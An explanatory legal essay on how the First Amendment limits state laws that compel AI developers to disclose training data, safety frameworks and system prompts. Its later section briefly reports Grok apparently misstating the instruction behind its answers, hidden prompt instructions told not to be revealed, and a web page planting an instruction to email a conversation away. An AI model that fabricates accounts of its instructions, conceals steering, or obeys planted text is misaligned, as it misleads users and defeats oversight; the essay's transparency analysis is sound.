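# Legal limits on mandatory disclosure by AI developers: product facts and uncertain risks

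## What can a law make an AI developer disclose?

A compelled disclosure is a legal duty to publish or report information that the speaker might have kept to itself. Ingredient lists on food are an old example, and so are the accounts of listed companies. American states have begun to place such duties on the companies that develop AI systems. Four laws matter most:

- AB 2013, which became the California Legislature's *Civil Code section 3111*, requires developers of generative AI systems to post a summary of their training data, the material from which a model learns.
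- The California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025) requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework, a document on how they assess and limit severe risks from their models, and to report on new models and serious incidents.
- The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* imposes nearly the same duties in New York.
- Illinois's SB 315, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, adds a yearly audit by an independent third party.

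The frontier AI safety laws are California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. They share what Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls a "core regulatory template", and all three define a frontier model as one trained using more than 10^26 computing operations. New York's governor signed the final RAISE Act on March 27, 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), and it takes effect on January 1, 2027. Illinois's governor signed SB 315 on July 6, 2026, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). Part of the case for these laws is the California Legislature's finding that the major developers already published safety frameworks voluntarily, but that not every developer's reporting was consistent or sufficient.

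xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, has challenged AB 2013 in court. Its appeal was pending in June 2026, when *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws* (Sokhansanj and Arnold, 2026) set out what was at stake. The complaint rests on the idea that an order to publish is an order to speak, which may look odd to anyone who thinks of free speech as a protection against censorship.

### Why an order to publish counts as speech

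The First Amendment to the US Constitution bars the government from abridging the freedom of speech, and courts read that freedom to include the right not to speak. The Supreme Court established this protection in 1943, when it held that public schools could not force pupils to salute the flag. The Congressional Research Service's *Assessing Commercial Disclosure Requirements under the First Amendment* quotes the Court's description of the protection as a "fixed star in our constitutional constellation". In 1977, the Court held that officials could not punish a man for covering the state motto, "Live Free or Die", on his license plate, according to the First Amendment Encyclopedia.

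The Supreme Court has held that the right against compelled speech covers statements of fact, which would include a list of datasets, as well as professions of belief such as a flag salute. In *Riley v. National Federation of the Blind* (1988), it struck down a requirement that professional fundraisers tell potential donors what percentage of their collections over the previous twelve months had actually gone to charity. The Court treated the requirement as compelled speech because free speech covers "the decision of both what to say and what not to say", in the passage reproduced by The Volokh Conspiracy, a legal blog.

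In *Hurley v. Irish-American Gay Group of Boston* (1995), a dispute over who could march in a parade, the U.S. Supreme Court said that a speaker's right to shape its own message covers unwelcome statements of fact as well as opinions. The Court also said that a state may require "purely factual and uncontroversial information" in commercial advertising. Laws that compel factual statements are therefore not generally exempt from the First Amendment, but they are easier to justify when the facts are about something the speaker sells. Judges disagree about how wide that exception is.

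Companies, like people, can invoke the right not to speak. The leading case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Pacific Gas & Electric Co. v. Public Utilities Commission of California* (1986). The utility had long included a newsletter in its monthly bills, with political editorials alongside recipes and energy tips. The state commission decided that the spare space in the envelope belonged to the customers, and four times a year it gave that space to a ratepayers' group that opposed the company in rate hearings. The Court struck down the order. Justice Powell, writing for four of the eight justices who took part, reasoned that the company would have to spread hostile views and either answer them or appear to agree. He wrote that, for corporations as for individuals, "the choice to speak includes within it the choice of ...".

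A footnote in the same opinion matters just as much for AI developers. In it, Powell distinguished the ratepayers' messages from ordinary legal notices, such as a notice of a change in how the company calculates its rates, and added that states have "substantial leeway" over what information businesses must disclose. Companies therefore have a right against compelled speech, but states have some power to override it, and most of the litigation is about how much.

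A recent case from California, where AB 2013 and SB 53 apply, is relevant to AI disclosure laws. In *NetChoice, LLC v. Bonta* (2024), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, considered a law that required online businesses to write reports on whether their services might expose children to harmful material. *Ninth Circuit Strikes Down Key Part of the CA Age-Appropriate Design Code* (2024), from the Technology & Marketing Law Blog, quotes two separate reasons why the First Amendment applied. The reports required businesses "to opine on potential harm to children", and the forced disclosure of information, "even purely commercial information", is enough by itself to trigger the First Amendment. Under the second reason, the First Amendment would also apply to a law that required only a list of data sources.

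A disclosure law can stand even when the First Amendment applies, but the state has to justify it, and the burden ranges from light to very heavy depending on the kind of speech. The Congressional Research Service's *First Amendment Limitations on Disclosure Requirements* (2023) notes that many see disclosure requirements as less restrictive of speech than prohibitions, since the company remains free to say whatever else it likes. But the paper adds that the work of complying, and the penalties for mistakes, can lead a company to say less or nothing at all.

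### Four kinds of content

"Information" covers very different things, and separating them makes much of the disagreement easier to follow. The four labels below are an aid to analysis, and courts do not use them. The example is an imaginary chatbot that a company sells by subscription.

A *record* is a text or fact that already exists. An example is the chatbot's system prompt, which is text the developer adds to the model's input to steer its answers. Users usually don't see it. The company can disclose the prompt by copying a file, without making any judgment, and an inspector with access to the servers could compare the published text with the one in use.

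A *measurement* is a test result or an observed event. Suppose the company asks the chatbot 100 questions about laboratory work with dangerous viruses, and it answers 62 correctly. That figure depends on which questions the company chose, how many attempts it allowed, and whether it left the safeguards on. But once the company states its method, the figure is either right or wrong, and another laboratory could repeat the test.

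A *forecast* is a prediction, such as the chance that the chatbot will help someone cause mass harm in the coming year. The score of 62 is relevant to that chance, but so are things that no test of the chatbot can measure, such as how many people with bad intentions will use it and what they could have learned from a library. Two careful experts with the same test results might honestly estimate the chance at one in a thousand and one in a million. A year without such harm would barely help to show which estimate was better, since the first expert gave that outcome a probability of 99.9 percent and the second 99.9999 percent.

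A *judgment* is an evaluation, for instance of whether the chatbot's safeguards are adequate. People who all accepted a forecast of one in a million could still disagree about whether that risk is low enough, because the answer depends on how much good the chatbot does, who bears the danger and what stricter safeguards would cost.

Records and measurements make up factual disclosure. A duty that needs a forecast or a judgment about possible harm is uncertain-risk disclosure.

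Statutes usually mix the kinds of disclosure. AB 2013's twelve topics include the dates on which the developer first used its datasets and whether it bought or licensed them, which are matters of record. They also include how the datasets further the system's intended purpose, which takes some interpretation, and whether the datasets contain copyrighted material, which can be a legal question. SB 53 requires a single report to give a model's release date and supported languages and, from the largest developers, summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk. Developers must also report the date of any critical safety incident and why it meets the legal definition.

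The New York State Senate opens its act with a finding that "objective" disclosures are necessary. The act defines catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material" risk that a model will materially contribute to more than fifty deaths or serious injuries, or to more than a billion dollars of damage, in a single incident of certain kinds. A developer needs both forecasting and judgment to decide whether a risk meets this definition.

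If a company already has a written record of a forecast, an order to publish "the assessment you made in March" does not force it to form a new opinion, but the published words still express an opinion. It is unclear whether such an order compels disclosure of a fact or an opinion, and a good part of the frontier AI safety laws depends on the answer.

### Users, the public and the government

The same content can go to different readers, and some disclosures reach users inside the product. *First Amendment Tech Transparency Roadmap* (Branum, 2025), a guide for legislators from the nonprofit Center for Democracy & Technology, gives the example of a notice on a subscription chatbot that AI generates the responses and that they may contain errors. Such a notice has to be short, and it appears beside the company's own messages to customers.

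Other disclosures go to the general public. Developers must post their AB 2013 summaries and SB 53 safety frameworks on their websites, where the most likely readers are journalists, researchers and competitors rather than ordinary users.

A third group of duties requires developers to report to a government agency. Under SB 53, the largest developers must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their own models, by default every three months. These summaries are confidential and exempt from the state's public records law. New York requires similar reports to an office in its Department of Financial Services.

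Different readers may also get different versions of the same document. Under the engrossed text of the Illinois bill, an official version from before final passage, the auditor could see a developer's unredacted materials, while the public would get a summary of the findings and a redacted copy of the auditor's report.

The legal limits on mandatory disclosure can depend partly on who receives the information. The Congressional Research Service says that disclosure to the public may be more likely to chill speech than disclosure to the government. It cites a 2011 decision in which a federal appeals court applied a very lenient standard and upheld certain duties to report to the Securities and Exchange Commission. The court gave weight to the fact that only the agency received the information.

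Requiring a confidential report to an agency is probably safer for a legislature than requiring public disclosure, but a court could still strike down the requirement. In 2021 the Supreme Court struck down a California rule that made charities disclose their donors' names, and it indicated that such laws need a strong justification even when only the state sees the names. The Court based that decision on freedom of association, which a report about a chatbot would rarely affect.

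### Facts and uncertain risks

A state can compel records and measurements more easily than forecasts and judgments, though it is unclear how far that holds. Sokhansanj and Arnold advise legislators to tie public disclosure duties to the product and to require facts rather than judgments. In recent cases, they write, judges seem warier of disclosures that suggest a product is harmful, or that undercut the company's own message, than of disclosures that tell users how the product works. They add that this pattern "isn't a formal doctrinal rule".

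A plausible reason for the pattern is that publishing a system prompt doesn't require a company to endorse anything, while stating that its product might help to kill thousands of people commits it to a view it may sincerely reject. Risk estimates are also harder to police. A state can prove that a published prompt is not the real one, but it will struggle to prove that "one in a million" was wrong. If officials start correcting such numbers, the forecast becomes the government's rather than the company's.

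However, the forecast is often what people most want to know. A reader who learns only that the chatbot scored 62 out of 100 on questions about viruses may have no idea whether to worry. If states can obtain only records and measurements, the public has to assess the risk itself, with far less knowledge than the developer has.

The line between fact and forecast does not match the outcomes exactly either. The Court struck down the disclosure requirement in *Riley* even though the fundraisers' percentage was a plain fact. Branum classifies a notice that a chatbot's answers may contain errors as a factual and uncontroversial disclosure, but cautions that courts may not accept a required warning about possible "existential risks to humanity" in a developer's terms of service as factual or uncontroversial. Both statements concern what might happen in the future, but hardly anyone disputes that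 chatbots make mistakes, while many people dispute the existential risk. The legal limit may therefore depend partly on how disputed a statement is, and not only on whether it is a fact or a forecast.

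## Which free-speech test does a disclosure law face?

A judge hearing a free-speech challenge to a disclosure law must first choose a test, and the choice often decides the case. American courts use three main tests. Strict scrutiny is the hardest to pass, and Sokhansanj and Arnold write that laws rarely survive it. Intermediate scrutiny comes from *Central Hudson*, a 1980 case about advertising by an electric utility. The most lenient, which most disclosure laws survive, is named after the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel of the Supreme Court of Ohio* (1985).

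| Test | What the state has to show | Speech it usually covers |
|---|---|---|
| Strict scrutiny | A compelling interest, and a law narrowly tailored to it | Most speech outside commerce |
| Intermediate scrutiny | A substantial interest, and a law that directly advances it without going further than necessary | Commercial speech |
| *Zauderer* review | A reasonable link between the disclosure and the state's interest, and no undue burden | Purely factual and uncontroversial disclosures in commercial speech |

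A court picks a test by asking whether the law compels speech and whether that speech is commercial, purely factual and uncontroversial. It then asks whether the state has justified the burden. For example, suppose a state requires anyone who sells a chatbot subscription to list, on the sign-up page, the month in which the chatbot's training data ends. Buyers have a reason to care, because a chatbot with old data may lack information about recent events.

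### Does the law compel speech?

The imaginary law clearly compels speech, because the company has to publish a sentence it might have left out. Some duties to supply information get easier treatment because they support a rule about conduct. Branum gives the example of a developer that must run its data centers on at least 50 percent renewable energy and submit documents to prove it. A court would probably ask only whether that paperwork was rationally related to a legitimate purpose. But the Congressional Research Service notes that the line between speech and conduct can be difficult to draw, and that the Supreme Court has not often upheld laws on this ground. This argument would also do little to defend a law that makes a developer describe its training data without restricting what data it may use, because the description would not support any rule about conduct.

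The U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Chiles v. Salazar* (2026) makes it riskier for states to argue that a law affects speech only incidentally. Colorado had barred licensed counselors from trying to change a minor's sexual orientation or gender identity, and Kaley Chiles, a counselor who only talks with her clients, sued. The state argued that it was regulating a treatment, but eight of the nine justices disagreed, and the Court sent the case back for more demanding review. Colorado's law suppressed a viewpoint and compelled no disclosure, so the holding doesn't decide any disclosure case. However, the Court's general rule carries over to disclosure laws. Rules about the content of speech are presumptively unconstitutional and face strict scrutiny unless an exception applies, and the Court recognized one exception for the disclosure of factual, noncontroversial information in commercial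 speech.

A state that defends a disclosure law therefore usually starts at strict scrutiny and has to argue its way down.

### Is the speech commercial?

*Central Hudson* concerned a ban on advertising that encouraged people to use electricity. New York's utility regulator imposed the ban during the 1973 fuel shortage and kept it after the shortage ended. The Supreme Court accepted that saving energy was a substantial interest and that the ban directly advanced it, since advertising raises demand. But the Court struck down the ban because it went further than necessary, also covering advertisements for electrical devices that would have saved energy. Under the Court's test, the state may ban commercial speech that misleads people or promotes something illegal, but restrictions on other commercial speech must meet the requirements in the table's middle row.

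The Court has used a narrow and a wider definition of commercial speech. Under the narrow one, commercial speech "does no more than propose a commercial transaction", as an advertisement does. The wider one includes speech that relates only to the economic interests of the speaker and its audience. A notice on a chatbot's sign-up page fits both. The definitions give different results when a company has to post a long technical report that a customer might consult before buying but that doesn't offer anything for sale.

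The biggest current dispute on this point concerns drug prices. Oregon requires drug companies to explain certain price increases, including "all major financial and nonfinancial factors" behind the decision (the state's wording, quoted in Morgan (2026), *Justices’ “CVSG” Signals Interest in Drug Companies’ Challenge to Oregon Compelled Speech*). The companies send these reports to a state department, which generally posts them online. In August 2025 the Ninth Circuit held that the reports were commercial speech and that the duty to disclose internal pricing information survived intermediate scrutiny, according to *Pharmaceutical Research and Manufacturers of America v. Stolfi*, a page on the case by the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business group that had filed a brief against the law.

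The case for the wider definition is that buyers can use a fact about a product wherever it appears. Shoppers compare drugs or chatbots before anyone makes them an offer. Opponents worry that almost anything about a company might interest some buyer. According to Morgan, whose organization opposes the Oregon law, xAI warned in a brief supporting the drug companies that a state could then demand whatever it thinks consumers might find interesting. That seems overstated, because the state would still have to pass intermediate scrutiny. But most disclosure laws would benefit greatly from avoiding strict scrutiny, which laws rarely survive.

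A federal trial court in New York took a narrower approach in August 2026, when it upheld a law on how social media companies report their content moderation. Mondaq's *S.D.N.Y. Upholds New York’s Social Media Content Moderation Disclosure Law* explains that the judge considered a platform's current policies commercial speech because they are part of the terms it offers users. Requiring the platform to explain why it adopted those policies would have been different. That is hard to reconcile with the Ninth Circuit's decision on Oregon's law, which requires companies to give reasons for their prices, because the Ninth Circuit called those reasons commercial. Perhaps reasons for a price are closer to commerce than reasons for a moderation policy, since the price is the central term of any sale.

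A statement about money can lose its status as commercial speech because of the speech around it. In *Riley*, the 1988 case on professional fundraisers, North Carolina argued that the share of donations reaching charity was a commercial fact. The Supreme Court answered that this fact would be "inextricably intertwined" with the appeal for the charity's cause, which the First Amendment fully protects, so it applied the test for fully protected speech. The Court also noted that the state could publish the financial forms fundraisers already had to file, which would give the public the same figure without making fundraisers state it during an appeal.

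Under *Riley*, the test can depend on where the state requires an AI developer to put a disclosure. On a sign-up page, the training-data month appears in a commercial setting, beside a price and a payment button. If the state required the same month at the top of every essay the developer published about AI policy, the developer would have a good argument for strict scrutiny.

A court that finds the speech is not commercial normally applies strict scrutiny, as the court did for the reports on harm to children in *NetChoice v. Bonta*.

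### Is the statement purely factual?

In 1982 Philip Zauderer, a lawyer in Columbus, Ohio, advertised in 36 newspapers for clients injured by the Dalkon Shield, a contraceptive device. The advertisement included a drawing of the device and some legal advice, and promised that clients who recovered nothing would owe no legal fees. He filed lawsuits for 106 women. Ohio disciplined him for the drawing, for the advice, and for not saying that clients who lost might still have to pay court costs.

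The U.S. Supreme Court ruled for Zauderer on the drawing and the advice, where Ohio had restricted truthful speech, but for Ohio on the missing sentence about costs. It reasoned that the First Amendment protects commercial speech mainly because consumers benefit from the information, so an advertiser has only a "minimal" interest in withholding a particular fact. Ohio had asked for "purely factual and uncontroversial information" about the terms of the lawyer's services. The Court held that Ohio could require this as long as the requirement was reasonably related to preventing deception.

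The Court also didn't require the state to produce a survey showing that readers confuse "fees" with "costs", because the risk of confusion was obvious. And it refused to strike down a disclosure rule merely because someone could think of a less restrictive alternative, or because the rule dealt with only part of a problem.

Ohio wanted Zauderer to say that a client who loses may have to pay, which is partly a statement about the future. The Court still treated it as factual. The statement described the terms of a deal and did not estimate how likely the client was to lose. Similarly, a chatbot company could tell customers that its contract doesn't cover losses caused by wrong answers. A requirement to state the probability of such losses would be much harder to bring under *Zauderer*.

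The Supreme Court applied the test again in *Milavetz, Gallop & Milavetz v. United States* (2010). Congress had required businesses that help people with bankruptcy to identify themselves in advertisements as "debt relief agencies", and a Minnesota law firm objected that the label would confuse the public. The Court upheld the requirement because advertisements that promise debt relief without mentioning bankruptcy can mislead people. The label was also factual despite the firm's objection, since it accurately described the firm's legal status and the kind of help it gave.

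In many cases, nobody disputes that the required disclosure is factual. The D.C. Circuit's *American Meat Institute v. United States Department of Agriculture* (2014) concerned labels showing where an animal had lived and died. Under an earlier rule, a package might have read "Product of the United States and Canada". A 2013 rule required more detail, such as "Born in Canada, Raised and Slaughtered in the United States". The trade associations that sued, representing livestock producers, feedlots and meat packers, did not dispute that the labels were factual. The court left open the possibility that true facts could be so one-sided or incomplete that they would fail the test. It also said that the disclosure has to relate to the good or service on offer. A law that made chatbot companies publish their executives' voting records would have trouble meeting that requirement.

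A disclosure law that fails at this step can still be upheld. Sokhansanj and Arnold describe some courts that then ask whether the law passes intermediate scrutiny, and others that start with intermediate scrutiny and never decide the *Zauderer* question if the law passes.

### Is it uncontroversial?

Courts haven't agreed on whether "uncontroversial" describes the statement or its subject. On one reading, a statement is uncontroversial if nobody seriously disputes that it is true. The other reading also requires that its subject not divide the public.

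The D.C. Circuit considered both in the meat case and did not need to choose between them. The associations accepted that the required facts were true, and the court saw nothing divisive in the message that a cow was born in Canada. The word "slaughtered" came closest to being controversial. The court could understand the complaint that it carried an innuendo, but sellers could write "harvested" instead.

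Four years later, *National Institute of Family and Life Advocates v. Becerra* (*NIFLA*) greatly strengthened the second reading. Many pregnancy centers in California opposed abortion. A state law required licensed centers to tell clients that the state offered free or low-cost services, including abortion, and to give a telephone number. Nobody doubted that the notice was true. The Supreme Court held, by five votes to four, that *Zauderer* did not apply, because the notice described the state's services rather than the centers' own, and because its subject was abortion, "anything but an 'uncontroversial' topic". The Court added that the notice would probably fail even intermediate scrutiny, since California could have informed women itself through an advertising campaign.

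Stenz (2019) writes in *The Demise of Zauderer* that other courts applying the standard had considered only whether the information was true. At least one appeals court, in the meat case, had already left open whether a disclosure had to be more than true, but *NIFLA* was the first time the Supreme Court declined to apply *Zauderer* review partly because of the disclosure's topic.

How far the change goes is unclear, because the Court gave two reasons and didn't say whether either would have been enough alone. In a brief, the State of West Virginia (2026) and ten other states argue for a broad test based on the topic. They supported a Christian day care center that objected to a notice about children's freedom to attend religious activities of their parents' choice. The states argue that the notice could not be uncontroversial because religion is hotly debated. They also quote a trial judge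 as saying that "nobody knows exactly" what "uncontroversial" means.

"Uncontroversial" should arguably mean something more than true, since otherwise it would add nothing to "purely factual". But a test based only on the topic would count many accurate facts that buyers want as controversial, because people fight about the subjects they concern. A company could also help to make its own disclosure controversial by campaigning against it. Under a middle position, courts would ask whether the required words push the company to take a side. The Ninth Circuit came close to this in 2019, when it upheld a notice about cell phone radiation partly because the notice did not make retailers take sides in "a heated political controversy". Later panels of the same court, however, have treated scientific disputes as controversies too.

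The month in which a chatbot's training data ends is uncontroversial on any of these readings. The number of copyrighted books in that data is harder to classify. If the developer's files establish the number, it is undisputed in the first sense, but the use of such books is bitterly contested, and a court that looked only at the topic might decline to apply the lenient test.

### Is the burden justified?

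A requirement to disclose a plain fact can still fail if it is unjustified or too burdensome. The second dispute in *NIFLA* was over California's requirement that pregnancy centers without a medical license say so at their premises and in their advertisements. The Court didn't decide whether *Zauderer* applied, because it thought the notice would fail even that test. On the evidence presented, the state's concern that women might not know they were dealing with unlicensed staff was purely hypothetical. The burden was also heavy, since a billboard with the two words "Choose Life" would have needed a 29-word government statement in as many as 13 languages.

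In an older case with a similar problem, Florida required professionals who called themselves specialists to include a disclaimer so detailed that the rule worked like a ban. As the D.C. Circuit recalled, it effectively kept the word "specialist" off business cards and out of telephone directories.

A single line on a sign-up page is a light burden by comparison. Length matters less on a company's own website than on a billboard, so objections to published AI reports are more likely to concern other burdens, such as the cost of preparing them or the loss of trade secrets.

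### Can the lenient test reach beyond misleading advertising?

Courts disagree about which purposes can justify a disclosure requirement under *Zauderer*. In its holding, the Court mentioned only "preventing deception of consumers". In *Milavetz*, too, the government relied only on its interest in correcting misleading advertisements. If *Zauderer* covers only preventing deception, the requirement to state the month on the chatbot page gets lenient review only where the company's advertising would mislead people without it. A company that says nothing about how recent its data is could argue that it has misled nobody. If that argument succeeded, the state would have to meet intermediate scrutiny.

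Before 2014, several D.C. Circuit decisions had pointed toward this narrow reading. To settle the matter, the court heard the meat case en banc, with all eleven participating judges. Judge Williams, writing for the majority, noted that the Supreme Court would naturally have worded its rule around deception because the case before it was about deception. He gave more weight to the reason for the rule. If a company's interest in withholding a fact about its product is minimal, it stays minimal when the state requires disclosure for some other purpose. The D.C. Circuit overruled its earlier decisions to the extent that they conflicted with this reasoning, and cited First and Second Circuit decisions that had reached the same view.

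The government still needed a good enough purpose, and the court found one by combining several considerations. Congress had required labels of origin on various products since 1890. Consumers seemed to want them for food. In one survey, 71 to 73 percent said they would pay for the information, though the agency itself had warned that such answers are unreliable because respondents don't actually have to pay. Labels could also limit the damage from an outbreak of disease. Legislators had heard how the cantaloupe market collapsed after some imported melons proved to be contaminated and shoppers couldn't tell where the melons in stores came from.

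Once the court found the purpose adequate, the law met the rest of the test almost automatically. A state that restricts advertising to save energy has to show that the restriction works, but requiring sellers to state a fact obviously achieves the aim of informing buyers of it. The court observed that this may be why rules on clothing fibers, washing instructions and food ingredients had lasted for decades without a constitutional challenge.

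The majority did not decide whether a less than substantial interest would be enough. Judge Kavanaugh, who is now on the Supreme Court, agreed with the result but worried more about where the reasoning could lead. He wrote that some consumers might want to know the political affiliation of a business's owners, or whether a doctor had ever performed an abortion, but that their curiosity shouldn't be enough to compel an answer. He applied the *Central Hudson* test and upheld the labels because of the government's long-standing interest in supporting American farmers and manufacturers. Judge Rogers worried instead about the majority's remark that one could think of *Zauderer* as a shortcut through *Central Hudson*. Rogers thought that blurring the two would cause confusion and that *Zauderer* was a separate standard that was easier to meet. Two judges dissented. *COOL story, part 1* (2014),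 a commentary by the law professor Rebecca Tushnet, describes "deep divides" among the judges and suggests they wrote with a Supreme Court appeal in mind.

The broader reading seems better because it follows from the reason the Supreme Court gave, and the narrow reading would subject many ordinary product labels to a stricter test. *NIFLA* also slightly supports the broader reading. The majority said it was not questioning long-accepted health and safety warnings or purely factual and uncontroversial disclosures about commercial products, and it did not limit that remark to deception.

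The narrow reading still has real support. A seller who has misled people, unlike one who merely stayed silent, has created the problem that the disclosure corrects. The Supreme Court has never upheld a disclosure under *Zauderer* for any purpose other than preventing deception. In 2024 Justice Thomas expressed doubt about the premise behind the test, in a passage that West Virginia quotes. Sokhansanj and Arnold call the narrow reading a minority position, but the trial judge in xAI's challenge to AB 2013 gave some weight to the same concern.

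### What the Supreme Court took up or refused in 2025 and 2026

On May 18, 2026, the Supreme Court declined to hear the day care case, *Foothills Christian Ministries v. Johnson*, according to Religion Clause's *Certiorari Denied In Christian Day Care's Challenge to California's Licensing Requirements* (2026). The Ninth Circuit had upheld the notice under *Zauderer*, and the petitioners asked the justices to decide whether that test extends beyond deceptive and misleading communications. On October 5, the justices also declined to hear a challenge to New York's ban on selling certain diet and muscle-building supplements to minors, according to McKay (2026) in *Justices Pass On Challenge To New York Diet Pill Law*. In its petition, the supplement industry had pointed to a split among the appeals courts over compelled commercial speech, as Spicer (2026) reported in *CRN Supreme Court Petition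 Notes Circuit Courts’ Split In Compelled Commercial Speech*. A refusal to hear a case sets no precedent and doesn't mean that the justices agree with the lower court, so the appeals courts remain split on both questions.

The Supreme Court also left a broad view of commercial speech in place for now. The Fifth Circuit had allowed Texas to enforce a law regulating app stores while a lawsuit continued, and on July 6, 2026, the Court issued a one-sentence order declining to intervene. Washington Legal Foundation's *Computer & Communications Industry Ass'n v. Paxton* (2026) criticizes the Fifth Circuit for treating app stores as engaged only in commercial speech. The Supreme Court did not say whether it agreed with that classification.

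The Oregon drug-price case could be more important. *Justices Seek Solicitor General's Views On Drug Pricing Law* (Moreno, 2026) reported that on June 22, 2026, the justices asked the federal government whether they should hear it. The Court makes such a request in only about a dozen cases a term, and Morgan cites an estimate that it then hears roughly 70 to 75 percent of them. SCOTUSblog's *Pharmaceutical Research and Manufacturers of America v. O’Day* lists the petition as pending. The question in the petition is whether a reporting requirement gets intermediate scrutiny, and passes it, so long as it aims to correct "information asymmetries" that are "product-specific", meaning that the seller knows things about the product that buyers don't.

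Almost every AI disclosure law rests on that kind of gap between developers and the public. If the Court takes the case and rules for the drug companies, states could find it harder to defend reports that go beyond what a customer sees at the point of sale. A ruling for Oregon would help states keep such reports under intermediate scrutiny. The question as framed doesn't cover the meaning of "uncontroversial", so even a decision on the merits might leave that dispute unresolved.

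## Could developers be required to publish their system prompts?

A system prompt is an existing record, so a duty to publish it should be among the easiest disclosure duties to defend in court. But no American court appears to have ruled on such a duty, so any answer has to be based on cases about other products.

### How hidden text reaches the model

When someone types a question into a chatbot, the company's software combines it with other text into one long input for the model. The input typically starts with the system prompt, followed by descriptions of tools such as web search, anything the product has stored about the user, the earlier conversation and the new message. The user normally sees only the conversation. The model keeps nothing between requests, so the software sends the whole input again each time.

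Developers train models to prioritize some parts of this input over others. *Who Controls the Conversation?* (Neumann, Pi and Singh, 2026) describes a ranking with the system prompt at the top, the user's message below it and text from tools at the bottom. If the system prompt forbids copyrighted content and the user asks for a picture of Mario and Luigi, the model should refuse. The ranking can also protect users. If a web page contains a planted instruction to email the conversation to a stranger, the model should ignore it.

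More than one company may contribute hidden text to the same conversation. A shop that builds a customer service bot on another company's model writes its own prompt, and the model's developer may insert more text before it. Changing a prompt is the quickest way to change what a chatbot tells people, because companies can do it almost instantly, while retraining a model can take weeks or months.

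### The Grok and Gemini incidents

In May 2025 xAI's chatbot Grok began answering unrelated questions with remarks about "white genocide" in South Africa. Grok told users that its creators had instructed it to accept the genocide as real, according to the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety. xAI apologized, blamed an employee's unauthorized change and reversed it. *Make The Prompt Public*, an essay by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, reproduces an instruction that Grok gave as the cause, which told it to reflect the genocide narrative in its answers "even if the query is unrelated". The essay warns that Grok may have invented the text, and that the real instruction may have entered through a connected tool. Nobody outside xAI could check, because the company only started publishing its prompts afterwards.

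In February 2024, Google's Gemini image generator drew the American Founding Fathers as Black women and produced racially diverse Nazi soldiers, and Google apologized (Burtell and Mahmood, 2026, *AI Transparency*). The AI Futures Project traces the pictures to a hidden instruction to specify different genders and ethnicities "if I forgot to do so". The "I" makes the company's text read as though the user had written it. The instruction ended with an order not to reveal it.

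Both incidents became public because the results were absurd. Burtell and Mahmood argue that the same kind of steering would be much harder to notice in answers about politics, where there is no obvious benchmark. A case closer to this occurred in February 2025, when an unauthorized change to Grok's prompt led to political censorship, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). An instruction to leave something out doesn't produce visibly strange results, so users who don't already know what is missing are unlikely to notice.

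### Who publishes prompts now

The Future of Life Institute checked nine companies using evidence up to June 3, 2026, and found that only Anthropic and xAI published the system prompts of their deployed models. The other seven were OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Mistral, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud. The Winter 2025 edition of the institute's assessment also listed Anthropic and xAI as the two that published theirs.

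Anthropic has posted the prompts for its Claude website and mobile apps since August 2024, and the 2026 index lists thirteen models with a count of updates for each. The published text doesn't cover the programming interface through which other businesses use Claude. It also omits the tool descriptions that the model receives, as the programmer Simon Willison first reported. xAI's public collection is broader in one respect, since it includes text that xAI inserts for business customers. But xAI had last updated it in December 2025, and an outsider couldn't tell whether the prompts had stayed the same for the five months since then or the public copy had gone out of date.

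xAI's collection has still been useful. Neumann and colleagues used it to follow Grok's instructions through a week in July 2025, after the chatbot had produced hate speech. On July 9 xAI deleted an instruction not to shy away from politically incorrect claims. On July 12 it added a similar one, and on July 15 it added another, that answers must not stem from the stated beliefs of Elon Musk or xAI. So publication didn't prevent a second scandal, but it let outsiders see what the company changed and when.

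### Who has proposed a duty

The AI Futures Project wants companies to publish their system prompts and model specifications, and wants governments to consider requiring it. A model specification is a longer document, used in training, that describes how a developer intends its model to behave. The group is worried about more than Grok. It expects people to get more of their information and opinions from AI, and it wants the public to be able to tell when a company steers them toward its owner's views or a drug sold by an advertiser.

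The America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the Trump administration, makes a similar complaint. In its brief, Burtell and Mahmood describe system prompts as hidden messages that can "nudge political framing". But their proposed federal law would require a "system specification" covering intended values, training objectives and known limitations, rather than the prompt itself. A draft statute by the policy analyst Dean Ball, the *Artificial Intelligence Transparency and Innovation Act of 2025* (Ball, 2025), takes the same approach for developers with at least 25 million monthly users whose products minors may foreseeably use. It would also require them to give their reasons for each substantive change to the document.

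These proposals are legally riskier than a duty to publish the prompt because they would require a company to write something new about contested matters when it describes its values, its areas of uncertainty and its reasons for changing course. Publishing a prompt only requires copying existing text. An order to publish an existing specification would fall between the two. It would require no new writing, but many specifications discuss ethics at length and read more like a statement of belief than a set of settings.

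The 2026 bills mostly do not address system prompts. Representative Don Beyer introduced the main federal transparency bill, the *AI Foundation Model Transparency Act of 2026* (U.S. Congress, 2026), on March 26. It would have the Federal Trade Commission write disclosure rules for large models, and its list of topics includes model specifications but not system prompts. In bills about chatbots, "transparency" usually means telling users that they are talking to an AI, according to *Common Chatbot Provisions* (Gluck and Fryc, 2026). MeriTalk reports that Senator Marsha Blackburn has instead proposed yearly outside audits for political bias.

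The U.S. Congress' *Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise Act of 2025* (2025), or RISE Act, is the proposal that most clearly covers prompts. Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced it in June 2025. It defines a model specification to include the system prompt and "any other text or images" that the product receives and the user can't see. That wording would cover the Gemini instruction wherever Google had inserted it. The bill would protect developers from certain lawsuits if they publish the specification, but it would not require them to publish it.

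### Why an exchange or a contract is different from a mandate

Under the RISE Act, a developer that published its model specification and a technical description of its product would be immune from civil liability for the product's errors when a professional, such as a doctor or lawyer, used it to serve a client. The immunity would not cover recklessness or willful misconduct. A developer that didn't publish these documents would break no law, but would face the same lawsuits as before.

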